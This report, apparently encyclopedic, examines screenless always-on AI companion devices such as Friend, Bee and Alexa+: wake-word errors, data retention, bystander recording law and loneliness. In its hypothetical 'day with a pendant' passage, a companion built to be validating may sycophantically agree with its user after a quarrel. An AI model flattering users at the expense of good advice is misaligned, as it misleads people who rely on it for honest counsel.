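# Voice-first AI companion devices: safety and behavioural concerns of always-on assistants without a screen

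## What a screenless AI companion is and which ones exist

A voice-first AI companion is a device, usually a pendant, speaker or toy, that holds spoken conversations with its owner and that people buy or use for company. Unlike a chatbot on a phone, it has no display, its microphones are always on, and both the owner and the device communicate mainly by speech. Its replies come from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, which the device usually reaches over the internet.

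Each of these design choices affects the user or the people nearby. Someone typing to a chatbot decides when to open the app, can scroll back over an odd answer, and can tap a link to a source or a helpline. On a device without a display, the user can't go back over a spoken answer without looking for a log in a phone app. Microphones that are always on also pick up visitors and passers-by who didn't choose to buy the device.

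"Always-on" means only that the microphones have power all the time. Some always-on devices send audio on only after a small detector on the device recognises a wake word, a phrase such as "Alexa". Others use continuous capture, processing all nearby speech whether or not anyone has addressed them. A kitchen speaker and a pendant can therefore both be always-on but process very different amounts of a day's speech.

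### Assistants, recorders and companions

Products with this hardware have served three purposes. A command assistant, such as Alexa on an Amazon speaker, carries out a request and goes quiet. A conversation recorder captures what people say around the wearer and turns it into transcripts, summaries and reminders. A companion is designed for conversation. Toys that converse with children are also companions.

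Companions and recorders use much the same hardware and differ mostly in software and marketing, so a product can combine features of both. A Fortune (2025) profile of the founder of Friend, the best-known companion pendant, described the device as having a microphone, a Bluetooth chip and an always-listening mode that uses Google's Gemini model for replies. Friend is a companion, but it listens all day as a recorder would so that it has something to talk about. Omi is a recorder that also does part of a companion's job. *The hottest AI wearables and gadgets you should know about*, a TechCrunch round-up (Forristal, 2026), described it as an $89 wearable that listens constantly, runs its owner's conversations through ChatGPT and uses what it has gathered to give personal advice.

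For this reason, a "companion device" is best defined by how its maker markets it or how its owner uses it. For example, an ordinary smart speaker becomes a companion device when someone who lives alone chats to it every evening.

Meta's Muse Charm falls just outside this category. Meta sells it for $299 as a pocket AI agent and notetaker, and it resembles a companion in that the owner chooses its name, look and voice. But the owner presses a button to talk to it, and it has a touchscreen of roughly two inches, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget* (2026).

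### From smart speakers to Friend

This line of devices starts with Amazon's Echo speakers, which went on sale in 2014 (Mitchell, 2026, *OpenAI's First Device Is a Screenless Smart Speaker That Moves*). The Echo and its Google rival began as command assistants. Both companies have since added conversational AI to them, and in June 2026 Google released a speaker designed for Gemini. *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that reviewers praised the Google speaker's more natural conversation but complained that it ignored some questions. The article also describes ElliQ, which Intuition Robotics released in 2022 to keep older adults company. ElliQ resembles a desk lamp with moving parts, starts conversations several times a day with a joke or a question, and keeps track of appointments and blood pressure.

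Wearables had a worse start. Humane released its AI Pin in 2024 as a hands-free alternative to the smartphone, and critics found it slow and prone to overheating. *Pendant Form Factor Undermines Success*, by the investment research firm Sacra, puts orders at about 10,000 against a goal of 100,000. HP bought Humane's software and team for $116 million in February 2025 and ended the product. Sacra concludes that consumers did not want a separate always-on badge. That may be right, but the Pin was an assistant that worked poorly, so its failure is weak evidence about whether people want a device to keep them company.

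Some of these devices are mainly recorders. Bee, a $49.99 pendant or wristband, records everything it hears, learns the wearer's routines and has a mute button. Limitless sold a $99 pendant for transcribing meetings and calls. Amazon announced its purchase of Bee in 2025, according to Mitchell (2026) in *AI Wearables to Know*, and Meta acquired Limitless that December and immediately wound down its hardware sales. Plaud, which stayed independent and sells recorders to doctors, lawyers and sales staff, had reached about $250 million in annualised revenue by September 2025, according to Sacra. So there is a market for devices that record conversations all day, at least among buyers with a specific use for the recordings.

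Friend has no such job. Its founder, Avi Schiffmann, announced it in July 2024 as a necklace that listens continually and sends messages to the wearer's phone, sometimes unprompted. MacRumors' *New 'Friend' Necklace Offers AI Companionship* (2024) gave the pre-order price as $99, while other outlets put the first model at $129. Protos' *Friend AI spent millions on mimicking friendship* explains that the price began at $99 and later rose to about $130.

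The early hardware was poor. A reviewer for Fortune (2025) often had to press her lips to the pendant and repeat herself, then wait seven to ten seconds for a reply, and some replies never came.

On July 30, 2026 the company relaunched Friend with a built-in speaker, so it now answers aloud, and raised the price to $249. Engadget's *That AI wearable you don't like just got worse* reports that the pendant's microphone is still always on, capturing continuously instead of waiting for a wake word. Each pendant comes with a voice and personality that the buyer cannot choose or change. Its memories of the owner last 30 days unless the owner pays $9.99 a month, according to Popa (2026) in *Friend’s AI pendant returns with a speaker, at double the price*.

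The company has marketed the pendant as "your closest confidant". Schiffmann has said that he designed it to be supportive and validating, and he distances it from productivity tools and romantic chatbots. PYMNTS's *Friend’s Talking Pendant Gives OpenAI’s Screenless Future a Voice* quotes a post in which he describes it as "some kind of confidant, friend, God, not really sure what it is".

### OpenAI's planned speaker

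OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has not yet unveiled the product most likely to take the category beyond enthusiasts. In 2025 it bought the hardware start-up of the former Apple designer Jony Ive for $6.5 billion. In January 2026 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company was "on track" to unveil a first device in the second half of the year, according to Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026). Nearly all the more specific details come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, chiefly at Bloomberg, and OpenAI has declined to comment on them.

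They describe the device as a portable speaker with no screen. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*, which relays the Bloomberg report, describes a camera and other sensors, a rechargeable battery, and mechanical parts that move on their own to make the device seem alive. The speaker would use its owner's emails to learn about them and would offer information without being asked. Its speech would come from a more advanced version of GPT-Live, OpenAI's full-duplex voice model, which can listen and talk at the same time.

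People at OpenAI reportedly call its speaker a computer for making busy people more productive. MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices* (2026) calls it a personal companion for the home. It could well be both, since it is supposed to run the lights, answer messages and have a personality. It is still unknown whether the speaker will wait for a wake word or capture continuously. One later report mentions lights that come on when it is listening, which hints that it may have separate listening and idle states.

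In February, MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) relayed an estimate that OpenAI's device would sell for $200 to $300 and launch in February 2027 at the earliest. By August the estimate was $300 to $400 and a launch sometime in 2027, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026). No unveiling or new launch date had been reported by early December 2026. Apple sued OpenAI in July over alleged theft of trade secrets, which OpenAI denies, and in October the judge said he was "highly likely" to bar any use of Apple's proprietary information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026).

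### How many people talk to an AI, and how many own a companion

Talking to an AI is already common. By OpenAI's own count in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features like Voice and Dictation. That figure overstates how many people use AI as they would a screenless companion. Dictation only turns speech into typed text, so some of these people speak a question and read the answer. They also mostly use phones, with a screen in front of them and an app they have chosen to open.

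Dedicated companions have far fewer users. Fortune reported in an October 2025 profile of Schiffmann that Friend had sold about 3,000 units and shipped 1,000, with revenue of roughly $348,000. That is $116 a pendant, which is consistent with a mix of $99 and $129 orders. Protos gives a lower figure of around 1,000 sold, also from Schiffmann, which may be the number shipped. Even on the higher count, ChatGPT has about 50,000 weekly users of its speech features for every first-generation Friend sold. The gap remained even though the company spent more than $1 million on advertising in the New York subway, where commuters defaced some of the posters.

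There is not much research on pendants because there are only a few thousand of them, so most of the evidence on attachment, loneliness and flattery comes from people using chatbots on phones and computers. This evidence can apply to a device that listens all day and speaks unprompted, but how far it applies has to be argued case by case.

### What the makers promise and what critics fear

Makers give two main arguments for these devices, the first of which is relief from screens. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised a device that brings "peace and calm" instead of more stress (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The argument has some merit, because a person who asks a question aloud does not pick up a phone and lose twenty minutes to it. The first Friend could not deliver that benefit because every reply arrived as a phone notification, a problem the new speaker fixes. But a device that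 speaks unprompted can also distract people, and its voice is probably no easier to ignore than a phone notification.

The other part is loneliness. Schiffmann has called Friend an expression of how lonely he has felt, and Intuition Robotics offers ElliQ as a comfort to older people. A patient voice may matter a good deal to someone with nobody to talk to late at night. Wright (2026), in *Friend Is Back With a New AI Pendant*, reports that many people nonetheless find the idea that AI could end loneliness dubious or even offensive. The more serious worry is displacement, where time with the AI replaces time with people and leaves the user more alone. Popa thinks the relaunch did nothing to address the objections about privacy and dependence. The Gadgeteer (2026) argues that speech makes matters harder, since wearing a pendant that talks unprompted in public is different from wearing one that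 sends quiet texts.

Both the promises and the fears go well beyond what experience with actual devices supports. Both could also prove true, since the same pendant could comfort one owner and isolate another, or do both to one person at different times.

### A day with a pendant

Nadia, a hypothetical user, has moved to a new city for work and wears a talking pendant like Friend. She puts it on at seven, and while she makes coffee it processes the radio, her humming and one side of a phone call with her landlord. She isn't sure where that audio goes, and press coverage of the first Friend was contradictory. MacRumors reported that nothing left the necklace, while Dezeen's *Friend AI necklace* reported that all recordings went to the cloud.

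An AI pendant, without being prompted, wishes its wearer luck for her job interview while she is on the bus. The remark is kind, and the other passengers hear it. A well-timed message also gives her a reason to keep wearing the device, which raises the question of what unprompted messages are for.

A woman wearing an AI companion as a pendant has lunch with a former colleague, who tells her about a medical diagnosis. She has forgotten she is wearing it, and he thinks it is jewellery, so he has not agreed to it listening.

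After an interview goes badly, a woman tells her AI pendant about it on the walk home. Its voice is warm and it answers at the right moments. She had meant to ring her brother, but by the time she gets home she no longer feels the need. Part of the reason may be that a human-sounding voice encourages attachment, and part may be that the pendant is starting to displace human contact, but one afternoon isn't enough to tell. When she does ring him they quarrel, and afterwards she asks the pendant whether she was unfair. It has heard only her half of the call, and its maker designed it to be validating. An AI that tends to agree with its user at the expense of good advice, which researchers call sycophancy, could do real damage here, with no friend present to question what it says.

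Her neighbour's six-year-old comes round and wants to know if the necklace is alive. Whatever it answers, nobody designed the answer for a child.

Late in the evening Nadia says, half to herself, that she doesn't see the point of any of it. A phone chatbot could keep a crisis line number on the screen, but the pendant has to recognise from sound alone that the remark is serious, then reply aloud with something she will remember in the morning. After thirty days, the pendant will lose access to the conversation unless she has paid for the subscription. If it does, copies may still remain on the company's servers.

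## How always-on listening works and where recordings go

When someone speaks to a companion device, the microphone picks up the sound, software turns it into text, and a language model may reduce the text to one line of stored memory. A company can keep the audio, text and memory in different places and for different lengths of time, so Nadia's pendant could lose access to a late-night conversation while a copy stayed on a server.

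### From the microphone to the cloud

An always-on device holds the last moments of sound in a rolling buffer, which new sound constantly overwrites. On a wake-word device, a detector scans this sound for the wake word, and no audio should leave the device until it finds a match. Noise can make the detector miss the word. In the laboratory tests in *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* (2025), a detector using a plain microphone missed 27% of wake words when the noise was 10 decibels stronger than the speech, and 95% when it was 20 decibels stronger. Noise cancellation cut those figures to 0.1% and 17%.

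Companies rarely publish how their detectors work, so the most detailed account comes from an outside study, *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, in which Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) gained full access to a first-generation Amazon Echo and decrypted its traffic with Amazon's servers. The detector for one wake word took up less than 2 megabytes. It scored each sound from 0 to 1 for likeness to the wake word. If the score was above 0.57, the Echo turned on its light and began sending audio. It treated scores between 0.1 and 0.57 as near misses and kept the audio on the device. The threshold dropped to 0.43 during music or a call, presumably because the Echo's own sound made its owner's voice harder to pick out.

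Amazon's servers then ran a larger detector on the same audio and, if they found no wake word, signalled the Echo to stop. This check took one or two seconds, by which time at least that much speech had left the house, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word, which the Echo had buffered. If the servers also falsely detected a wake word, ten seconds or more could go out. Depending on the wake word, roughly half of the false activations in the tests got past both checks, although Microsoft's servers let through only 8 of 197 false activations.

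The Echo and the other speakers sent audio only while their lights were on, except for one from Xiaomi, which appeared to upload speech that nearly matched its wake word even when its light was off.

Amazon still uses the two-step check, according to its *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. But when an owner joins Alexa+, the newer conversational version, Amazon switches on Follow Up Mode, which lets the owner keep talking without repeating "Alexa". Amazon acknowledges that the system sometimes mistakes a remark to another person in the room for a follow-up request. A companion needs a mode like this because nobody wants to say a wake word before every sentence of a chat, so the wake word does less to limit what a smart speaker sends as people use it more for company.

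### How often devices start recording by mistake

Lowering the detector's threshold makes the device miss fewer commands but respond to more speech that only resembles the wake word. Researchers therefore hold one error rate constant and measure the other. *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* compares detectors at 0.1 false alarms an hour. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026) sets its threshold to allow up to 0.5 an hour.

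A second check, after transcription, involves the same choice. In *Not All Speech Is Intent*, Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026) tested a language model that judges whether someone meant to address a Samsung assistant. A strict setting stopped 55% of false activations, but it also blocked 6% of clear requests and 21% of requests with background noise or similar problems. A lenient setting blocked no clear requests but stopped fewer than 3% of false activations. The researchers then added a layer that learns from users' reactions, such as "stop" or an awkward silence. At a middle setting, this version accepted 98% of clear requests but stopped only 41% of false activations.

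If a household's speaker hears six hours of speech a day, including television, then at 0.5 false activations an hour it would start recording by mistake three times a day, or about 1,100 times a year. At 0.1 an hour, it would do so about 220 times a year.

Two studies from 2020 measured how often commercial smart speakers activate by mistake. Schönherr and colleagues placed 11 speakers about a metre from a loudspeaker in a soundproof chamber and played 13 day-long samples of television, news and recorded speech. Over those 312 hours, "Alexa" produced 100 false activations, "OK Google" 23 and "Hey Siri" 9. Speakers mistook "a lesson" for "Alexa" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of television dialogue to seven speakers. The Invoke, which uses Microsoft's Cortana assistant, performed worst in their American tests,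 activating wrongly at 54 different points. Their much-quoted figure of 0.95 false activations an hour is a peak, not an average. According to the team's project page, the published results replace preliminary ones that remain online.

| Basis of the estimate | False activations per hour of speech | Per day, at six hours of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* | 0.5 | 3 |
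| Level in *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| "Alexa", Schönherr and colleagues | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| "OK Google", Schönherr and colleagues | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| "Hey Siri", Schönherr and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Invoke, Dubois and colleagues | 0.40 | 2.4 |

The rates from both 2020 studies are probably too high for a single hearing, because each team played its audio at least twice and pooled the results. Dubois and colleagues found that most errors recurred in fewer than a quarter of their runs. Television dialogue is also denser than talk in most homes.

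*Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024), a later study in real homes, found far fewer false activations. Researchers put 15 Echo Dots in older people's homes for four weeks, each beside a recorder that started when the Echo's light came on. They counted 15 false activations among 2,552 interactions, or about one per speaker over the four weeks, even with Follow Up Mode on. There may have been little conversation to mishear, since 11 of the 15 speakers went to people living alone, or the newer generation of Echo Dot may have made fewer errors. The study can't separate these explanations, but it suggests that a current speaker in a quiet home makes this mistake closer to once a month than once a day.

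However, Saraswat and colleagues at Samsung still call false activations "a persistent challenge". Of the 3,667 interactions in their data, 1,309 were unintentional, but they don't explain how they chose the interactions, so we can't use the proportion to estimate how often false activations happen in use.

The length of false recordings matters as well as their number. On some of the speakers that Dubois and colleagues tested, one in ten false activations lasted at least ten seconds, which is long enough to record a name and a medical diagnosis.

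### Continuous capture

A pendant that captures continuously has no wake word, so it has no false activations. At most it needs a speech detector to separate talk from silence, and all detected speech goes on to the next stage. If a wake-word device activated falsely three times during a day with six hours of talk, for ten seconds each time, it would send out 30 seconds of unintended speech. A pendant worn through the same six hours would process 21,600 seconds, or 720 times as much.

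Bee, the recorder that Amazon bought, has a button that starts and stops recording and a green light that shows when it is recording, according to Amazon. BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare* adds that recording stops after 15 minutes of silence. On the first Friend, the wearer held down a light to talk to the pendant directly, but Tom's Guide's *I wore Friend, the AI companion that listens all day* reports that the light otherwise stayed on because the pendant was always listening. The light therefore couldn't show which remarks the device was processing.

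### From speech to stored memory

Once audio passes the detector, software transcribes it. Alexa sends the recording to Amazon's servers for this step. Errors at this stage are easy to overlook because the text looks normal. Amazon gives the example of a request for the weather in Austin that is transcribed as a request for the weather in Boston. Saraswat and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a line from a television resembles the wake word and produces a sensible transcript, with nothing in the text to show that nobody was talking to the device.

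A device that records several people must also work out who said what. Software compares stretches of speech and groups those that seem to come from the same voice, a step known as speaker separation or diarisation. This is harder when people talk over each other or sound alike. An error hardly matters for a command such as "play jazz", but a companion that builds up a profile of its owner could wrongly record a friend's drinking problem as the owner's.

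The language model then receives the text, often with stored facts about the user, and writes a reply. This can involve another company. Friend's pendant has used Google's Gemini model. Limitless, whose recording pendant Meta has stopped selling, tells people who talk to a wearer that outside AI providers may help transcribe and summarise the audio. When a user requests an add-on service from another firm, which Alexa calls a "skill", Amazon may send the developer the text of the request but not the voice recording.

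At this stage, misunderstanding seems to be a bigger problem than mishearing. In the Echo Dot study, the speaker transcribed requests wrongly 40 times but misinterpreted correctly transcribed requests 204 times. The study used the older Alexa, and Alexa+ may do better. But a language model can also reply fluently to the wrong meaning, which makes the mistake harder for the user to notice.

The system may then save details for later use. Alexa+ can remember that its owner likes Thai food. Bee searches months of conversations for recurring themes and changes in relationships. Saving turns a passing remark into a lasting description of a person, and a transcription error can remain long after anyone could check it against the audio. Amazon warns that anyone using a household's Alexa devices may be able to access notes the owner has asked Alexa+ to remember.

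### What sound reveals besides words

A voice carries information that a transcript leaves out, including the speaker's identity. Alexa's voice ID feature builds an acoustic model of a person's voice and stores it in the cloud, and Amazon deletes the model if Alexa hasn't recognised that voice for 18 months. Schönherr and colleagues note that a similar voice or a recording can fool voice profiles like these. Amazon warns that Alexa may not recognise a child, in which case the parental controls tied to that child's voice do not apply.

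Sounds can also hint at health. An owner can set some Echo speakers to detect coughing or snoring at chosen times, and Amazon says the speaker does this without storing or sending audio. Amazon's FAQs don't give an error rate for the feature. Coughs have many causes, and even a perfect cough detector would not identify which one was responsible.

Mood is harder to verify because nobody has a sure record of what a person felt at a given moment. Researchers therefore usually score mood detectors against other listeners' judgement or against acted emotions, and a high score does not show that a detector can tell tiredness from sadness in someone's home. Amazon says that Alexa+ can adapt its tone to sound excited or empathetic, and Bee reports "trends in how you're feeling". Amazon also says that Bee discards its audio, so any analysis of past weeks must rely on transcripts, other data such as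 emails and health readings, or labels saved during the conversation.

One inference from sound that has been tested is whether a person is addressing the device. The Samsung system judged this from pitch, speaking rate, background noise and the words themselves, but still missed most false activations at the setting described above. That result doesn't give an error rate for inferring mood or health. But people can usually tell at once whether someone is talking to them, so the system's difficulty with this task is a reason to doubt confident claims about detecting subtler states.

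Inferring whether anyone is home is much easier. An indicator in Alexa's calling features shows approved contacts and household members whether someone has recently been near a device. It relies on interactions with Alexa and, on models with screens, motion sensors. The timing of a few requests is enough to show that someone is home, whatever they said. A pendant that records when speech starts and stops could reveal even more about its wearer's day.

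### Human review and the court cases

In the summer of 2019 the press reported that manufacturers' employees were listening to some of their customers' recordings to transcribe and label them. For years many owners had assumed that only machines processed their recordings. Dubois and colleagues note that several companies had sent this work to contractors, and that some recordings contained private and intimate moments. Many companies paused their programmes after the outcry.

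Companies still use human reviewers, but are more open about it. Amazon says that people check "an extremely small sample" of Alexa interactions to improve the system, and owners can manage this use of their voice recordings in the settings. Meta can keep voice recordings from its AI glasses for up to a year, and changes the pitch of the voices before trained reviewers hear them. This may stop reviewers from recognising someone they know, but they can still hear any names or addresses spoken aloud.

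The largest US government case over stored voice recordings concerned Alexa and children. In 2023 the Justice Department sued Amazon on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer regulator. According to the FTC, Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely and, when parents asked it to delete them, deleted them from some databases but not others. The FTC also said the recordings helped Amazon train Alexa to understand children, whose speech differs from that of adults. According to the Justice Department, the complaint covered transcripts as well as audio, and a court order required Amazon to pay $25 million and delete inactive child profiles. The case was settled, so no court ruled on whether the claims were true. The allegations matter for companion devices because they describe a failure that users could not have seen, since parents who requested deletion had no way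 to check the other databases.

In a case that began in 2019, owners also accused Apple of recording private conversations after Siri activated by mistake and sharing them with third parties. Apple agreed to pay $95 million. The court's order, reproduced in Midpage's *Lopez v. Apple Inc*, covers unintended activations between September 17, 2014 and the end of 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Apple’s $95 Million Deal Over Siri Recordings Gets Final Nod* (2025) dates final approval to September 4, 2025, although Claim Depot's *Apple Siri $95 Million Privacy Class Action Settlement* gives October 14. Owners could claim up to $20 per device for up to five devices, and Apple agreed to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019, according to *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit*.

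Google denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $68 million to settle similar claims about Google Assistant, including that it used recordings made by mistake to target advertising, as Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) reports. A judge gave the deal preliminary approval in March 2026 and set a final hearing for October 1, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Assistant $68 Million Privacy Settlement Gets First Nod* (2026).

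The size of these payments is weak evidence of how often the assistants recorded by mistake, because both companies settled before a trial could establish a rate and the Apple claims covered ten years of devices. The cases do show that owners object strongly to accidental recordings a few seconds long. A continuous-capture pendant deliberately records far more. Its owner has agreed to that, but the people nearby may not have.

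### What Friend, Bee and Alexa+ keep

Alexa+ has the most detailed terms of the three. An owner can keep voice recordings, have Amazon delete them after 3 or 18 months, or choose not to save them. The "Don't save" option covers only the audio. Amazon's *Delete Alexa Voice Recordings and Transcripts Automatically* confirms that the company keeps transcripts until a chat has been inactive for 30 days. It uses them in the meantime to improve its services. Choosing "Don't save" also switches off voice ID, so the owner loses some personalisation.

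Even if someone deletes the transcripts too, Amazon may keep information the owner gave during a conversation and records of what Alexa did in response. It may also keep copies it has separated from the owner's account and systems it has already trained on the data. According to Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History*, Alexa+ does not accept spoken deletion requests, so the owner of a screenless speaker has to use the app or a website to make even these limited deletions.

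In the *Alexa Terms of Use*, Amazon's advice to people who don't want it to use sensitive personal data is "do not share it with Alexa". That is reasonable for someone setting a kitchen timer, but it rules out much of what someone who talks to a speaker because they are lonely would want to say.

Bee makes a stronger promise. T3's *Amazon is turning Bee's wearable into a proactive 'second brain'* quotes the company's statement that it has "never stored audio recordings". Amazon says that Bee processes speech in real time, and that only the customer can access the transcripts and summaries unless the customer shares them. Customers can delete both at any time. If the promise holds, it should rule out human review and training on private transcripts. But Amazon does not explain in its announcement how Bee can draft emails and find patterns across months of conversations without the company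 having access to the text. Encryption or processing on the phone might make this possible. A technical description or an outside audit would help buyers judge the claim.

Friend's position is less clear. MacRumors reported early on that nothing left the necklace. That is hard to reconcile with the later use of Gemini, which normally runs on Google's computers, although small versions can run on phones. The Tom's Guide reviewer found a statement in the app that Friend deletes recordings after processing. Neither that statement nor the 30-day memory limit for non-subscribers shows whether the company trains models on the text, or whether it deletes expired memories from its servers or only stops the pendant from using them in replies.

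A promise to delete audio may not cover the text derived from it. Suppose Nadia wears a pendant to lunch with a former colleague, who mentions his diagnosis. The pendant's maker could erase the recording within seconds and still hold a transcript of his exact words. If it deleted the transcript too, it might still keep a summary such as "former colleague is seriously ill, Nadia worried". The summary takes up almost no storage, is easy to search and is what the companion would use in later conversations. It is also harder to correct, because the audio that could prove it wrong is gone. A meaningful deletion control would have to track and remove everything derived from a recording.

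### Can on-device processing solve the problem?

The usual answer to these concerns is to process speech locally, which devices can do for narrow tasks. Wake-word detection and Alexa's cough detection already run on the device. The correction layer that Saraswat and colleagues tested stores its learned patterns there too, without raw audio or word-for-word transcripts, and typically adds less than 60 milliseconds of delay. Each of these produces a small output, often just a yes or no, so the device has little need to send anything else.

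Conversation needs much more computing power, which has pushed at least one large company toward processing in the cloud. Some Echo owners could once choose a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which processed their requests locally. Amazon ended it on March 28, 2025, saying in an email quoted by Gizmodo that its new generative AI features relied on the cloud. Amazon switched owners who had used the setting to "Don't save recordings", so their audio now goes to the company, which says it deletes recordings after processing them. The change affected few people directly, since only three Echo models had ever supported the local option, according to T3's *Your Amazon Echo smart speakers are losing key privacy feature*. But it shows that a company can withdraw a privacy feature after people have bought a device.

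A device can process speech locally and still send data to the cloud. Some Echo devices can handle simple commands, such as turning on a light, without an internet connection, but they send the recording of the request to Amazon when the connection returns. A pendant could likewise transcribe speech on its own chip and send the text to a cloud model, which would keep the sound of the voice private but not the words.

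A companion that transcribed, replied and remembered entirely on the owner's hardware would be a real improvement, because no employee could review its recordings and a company could not train on them or keep a forgotten copy in another database. But the owner would then have to protect the data, and anyone who unlocked the phone might read months of private conversation. It would also change little for Nadia's colleague, who would still be in the pendant's written record of the lunch without knowing the record existed.

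## People who are recorded without choosing it

Someone who buys a companion device accepts the maker's terms and gets an app for managing what it stores. Bystanders such as housemates, dinner guests, colleagues and the passenger in the next seat haven't agreed to those terms and don't have the app. A device without a display also gives them little sign that it is listening, and Nadia's former colleague thought her pendant was jewellery.

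Some makers acknowledge in their terms that bystanders may be recorded, but leave the wearer to deal with it. Bee advises customers not to record people without permission, and Limitless requires consent from everyone involved. But Riveros Gomez and Spector (2026), in *Who Really Controls Your Digital Likeness in the Age of AI Wearables?*, point out that these policies generally give recorded strangers no formal way to have the data deleted. The usual suggestion is to "contact the person who recorded you", which doesn't help people who don't know they were recorded. Limitless promises reasonable efforts to delete information about children under 13, and the two lawyers ask why it can't do the same for everyone else. One obstacle is that a company can find a stranger's words only by recognising their voice or name, so it might first have to collect more data about them.

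### One dinner under different laws

Suppose Nadia wears her AI pendant to a dinner for four at her friend Daniel's flat. It continuously captures speech, sends it to the company's servers and keeps a written summary. During dinner, Daniel tells his guests that he is about to lose his job. Whether Nadia has broken the law depends mostly on where the flat is.

Nadia probably hasn't broken the law by recording her own conversations with the pendant in New York. Federal and state law both allow recording if one party to the conversation consents, and she is a party. But her consent covers only conversations she takes part in. A table of four often splits into two pairs, and the pendant also picks up the pair she isn't talking to. If she leaves it on her chair while she takes a call in the hall, it records a conversation in which nobody has consented.

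The federal one-party consent rule does not protect people who record in order to commit a crime or a civil wrong. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), the appeals court for California and other western states applies this exception only when the person has a wrongful purpose beyond the recording itself. On that reading, a wearer who only wants company is unlikely to lose the rule's protection.

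Nadia is in more trouble in California. The law firm Epstein Becker Green explains that Section 632 of the state's Penal Code requires all parties to consent before anyone uses a device to record or eavesdrop on a confidential conversation. A conversation is confidential if the circumstances suggest that someone wants it to stay among those present, unless the speakers should expect others to overhear or record it. Daniel's news at his own table very likely qualifies, but might not in a crowded restaurant. Nadia could face a fine or jail, and the other three could each sue her for $5,000 per violation. She would have a good defence if she had explained the pendant at the door and everyone had agreed to it.

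In Germany, secretly recording a private conversation is a crime even for someone taking part in it. Under Section 201 of the Criminal Code, anyone who records another person's privately spoken words without authority faces up to three years in prison or a fine. Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the person recorded, so the ban does little for guests who never learn they were recorded.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, exempts people acting in a "purely personal or household" capacity. The exemption probably covers Nadia's use of the pendant at dinner, though it gives her no defence to the German criminal charge. It is less clear whether it covers her use of the pendant on the bus. In the Ryneš case of 2014, the EU's Court of Justice held that using a home security camera that covered a public footpath was not a purely household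 activity, and a court could reason the same way about a pendant that records strangers all day. The exemption doesn't cover the company that processes the recordings, so Daniel could ask the pendant's maker for his data. He would need to know which company to ask, and the company would need to be able to identify his words.

### Is the wearer or the maker liable?

Nadia is the obvious defendant in California because she brought the pendant and kept it on. Terms that make her responsible for getting consent don't protect her. But suing guests one at a time changes little, and lawyers have mostly sued the makers.

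A maker's main defence is that its product is only the customer's tool, like a tape recorder, and not a third party to the conversation. Courts applying California law have used two tests to assess this defence. The "extension" test treats a company as a third party only if it uses the conversation for its own purposes, while the "capability" test requires only that it could. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) reports that one federal judge chose the capability test in a case about an AI that takes pizza orders. The law is not yet settled, and Holland & Knight (2026) report early decisions for both sides.

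The most useful ruling so far came in August 2026 and concerns Otter, which transcribes online meetings. Otter argued that it only serves the account holder. The judge let the plaintiffs argue that it was a third-party eavesdropper because they had plausibly alleged that it kept conversations to develop its own AI models, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). She has not decided whether the allegation is true. If her reasoning holds, a pendant maker that trains on its customers' transcripts faces more legal risk than one that cannot read them.

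The ruling applies only partly to Daniel's situation, because Otter's users talk over the internet. California law has a separate section on intercepting communications in transit, which probably doesn't cover words spoken across a dinner table. Daniel would have to rely on Section 632 or on the federal law's protection of spoken conversation.

### Does it help if the device keeps no audio?

Bee says it never stores audio, but not storing audio probably doesn't put a device outside US recording laws. Federal law defines interception as using a device to acquire the contents of a conversation, which live transcription does, and California's Section 632 covers eavesdropping as well as recording.

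The court hearing *Chamberlain v. Granola*, filed in July 2026, may be the first to decide the point. Granola takes notes of meetings through the user's own microphone and speakers, and the company says it neither records nor saves audio. According to *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026), the plaintiff never used the product and wants to represent others captured by someone else's copy of it. Granola is the most like a pendant of all the meeting tools facing lawsuits, because no visible "bot" joins the call and the company promises on its website that "Other people in the room won't know it's there". It can post a notice in the meeting chat, but only if the customer turns this feature on, according to Barnes & Thornburg.

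A device that only transcribes may carry less legal risk in Germany, because the main offence in Section 201 of the Criminal Code requires a sound recording. A court would have to decide whether a few seconds of audio in a buffer count as one. Transcribing without keeping the audio makes little difference under the GDPR, since a transcript about Daniel's job is personal data even without his voice.

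### What the lawsuits have settled

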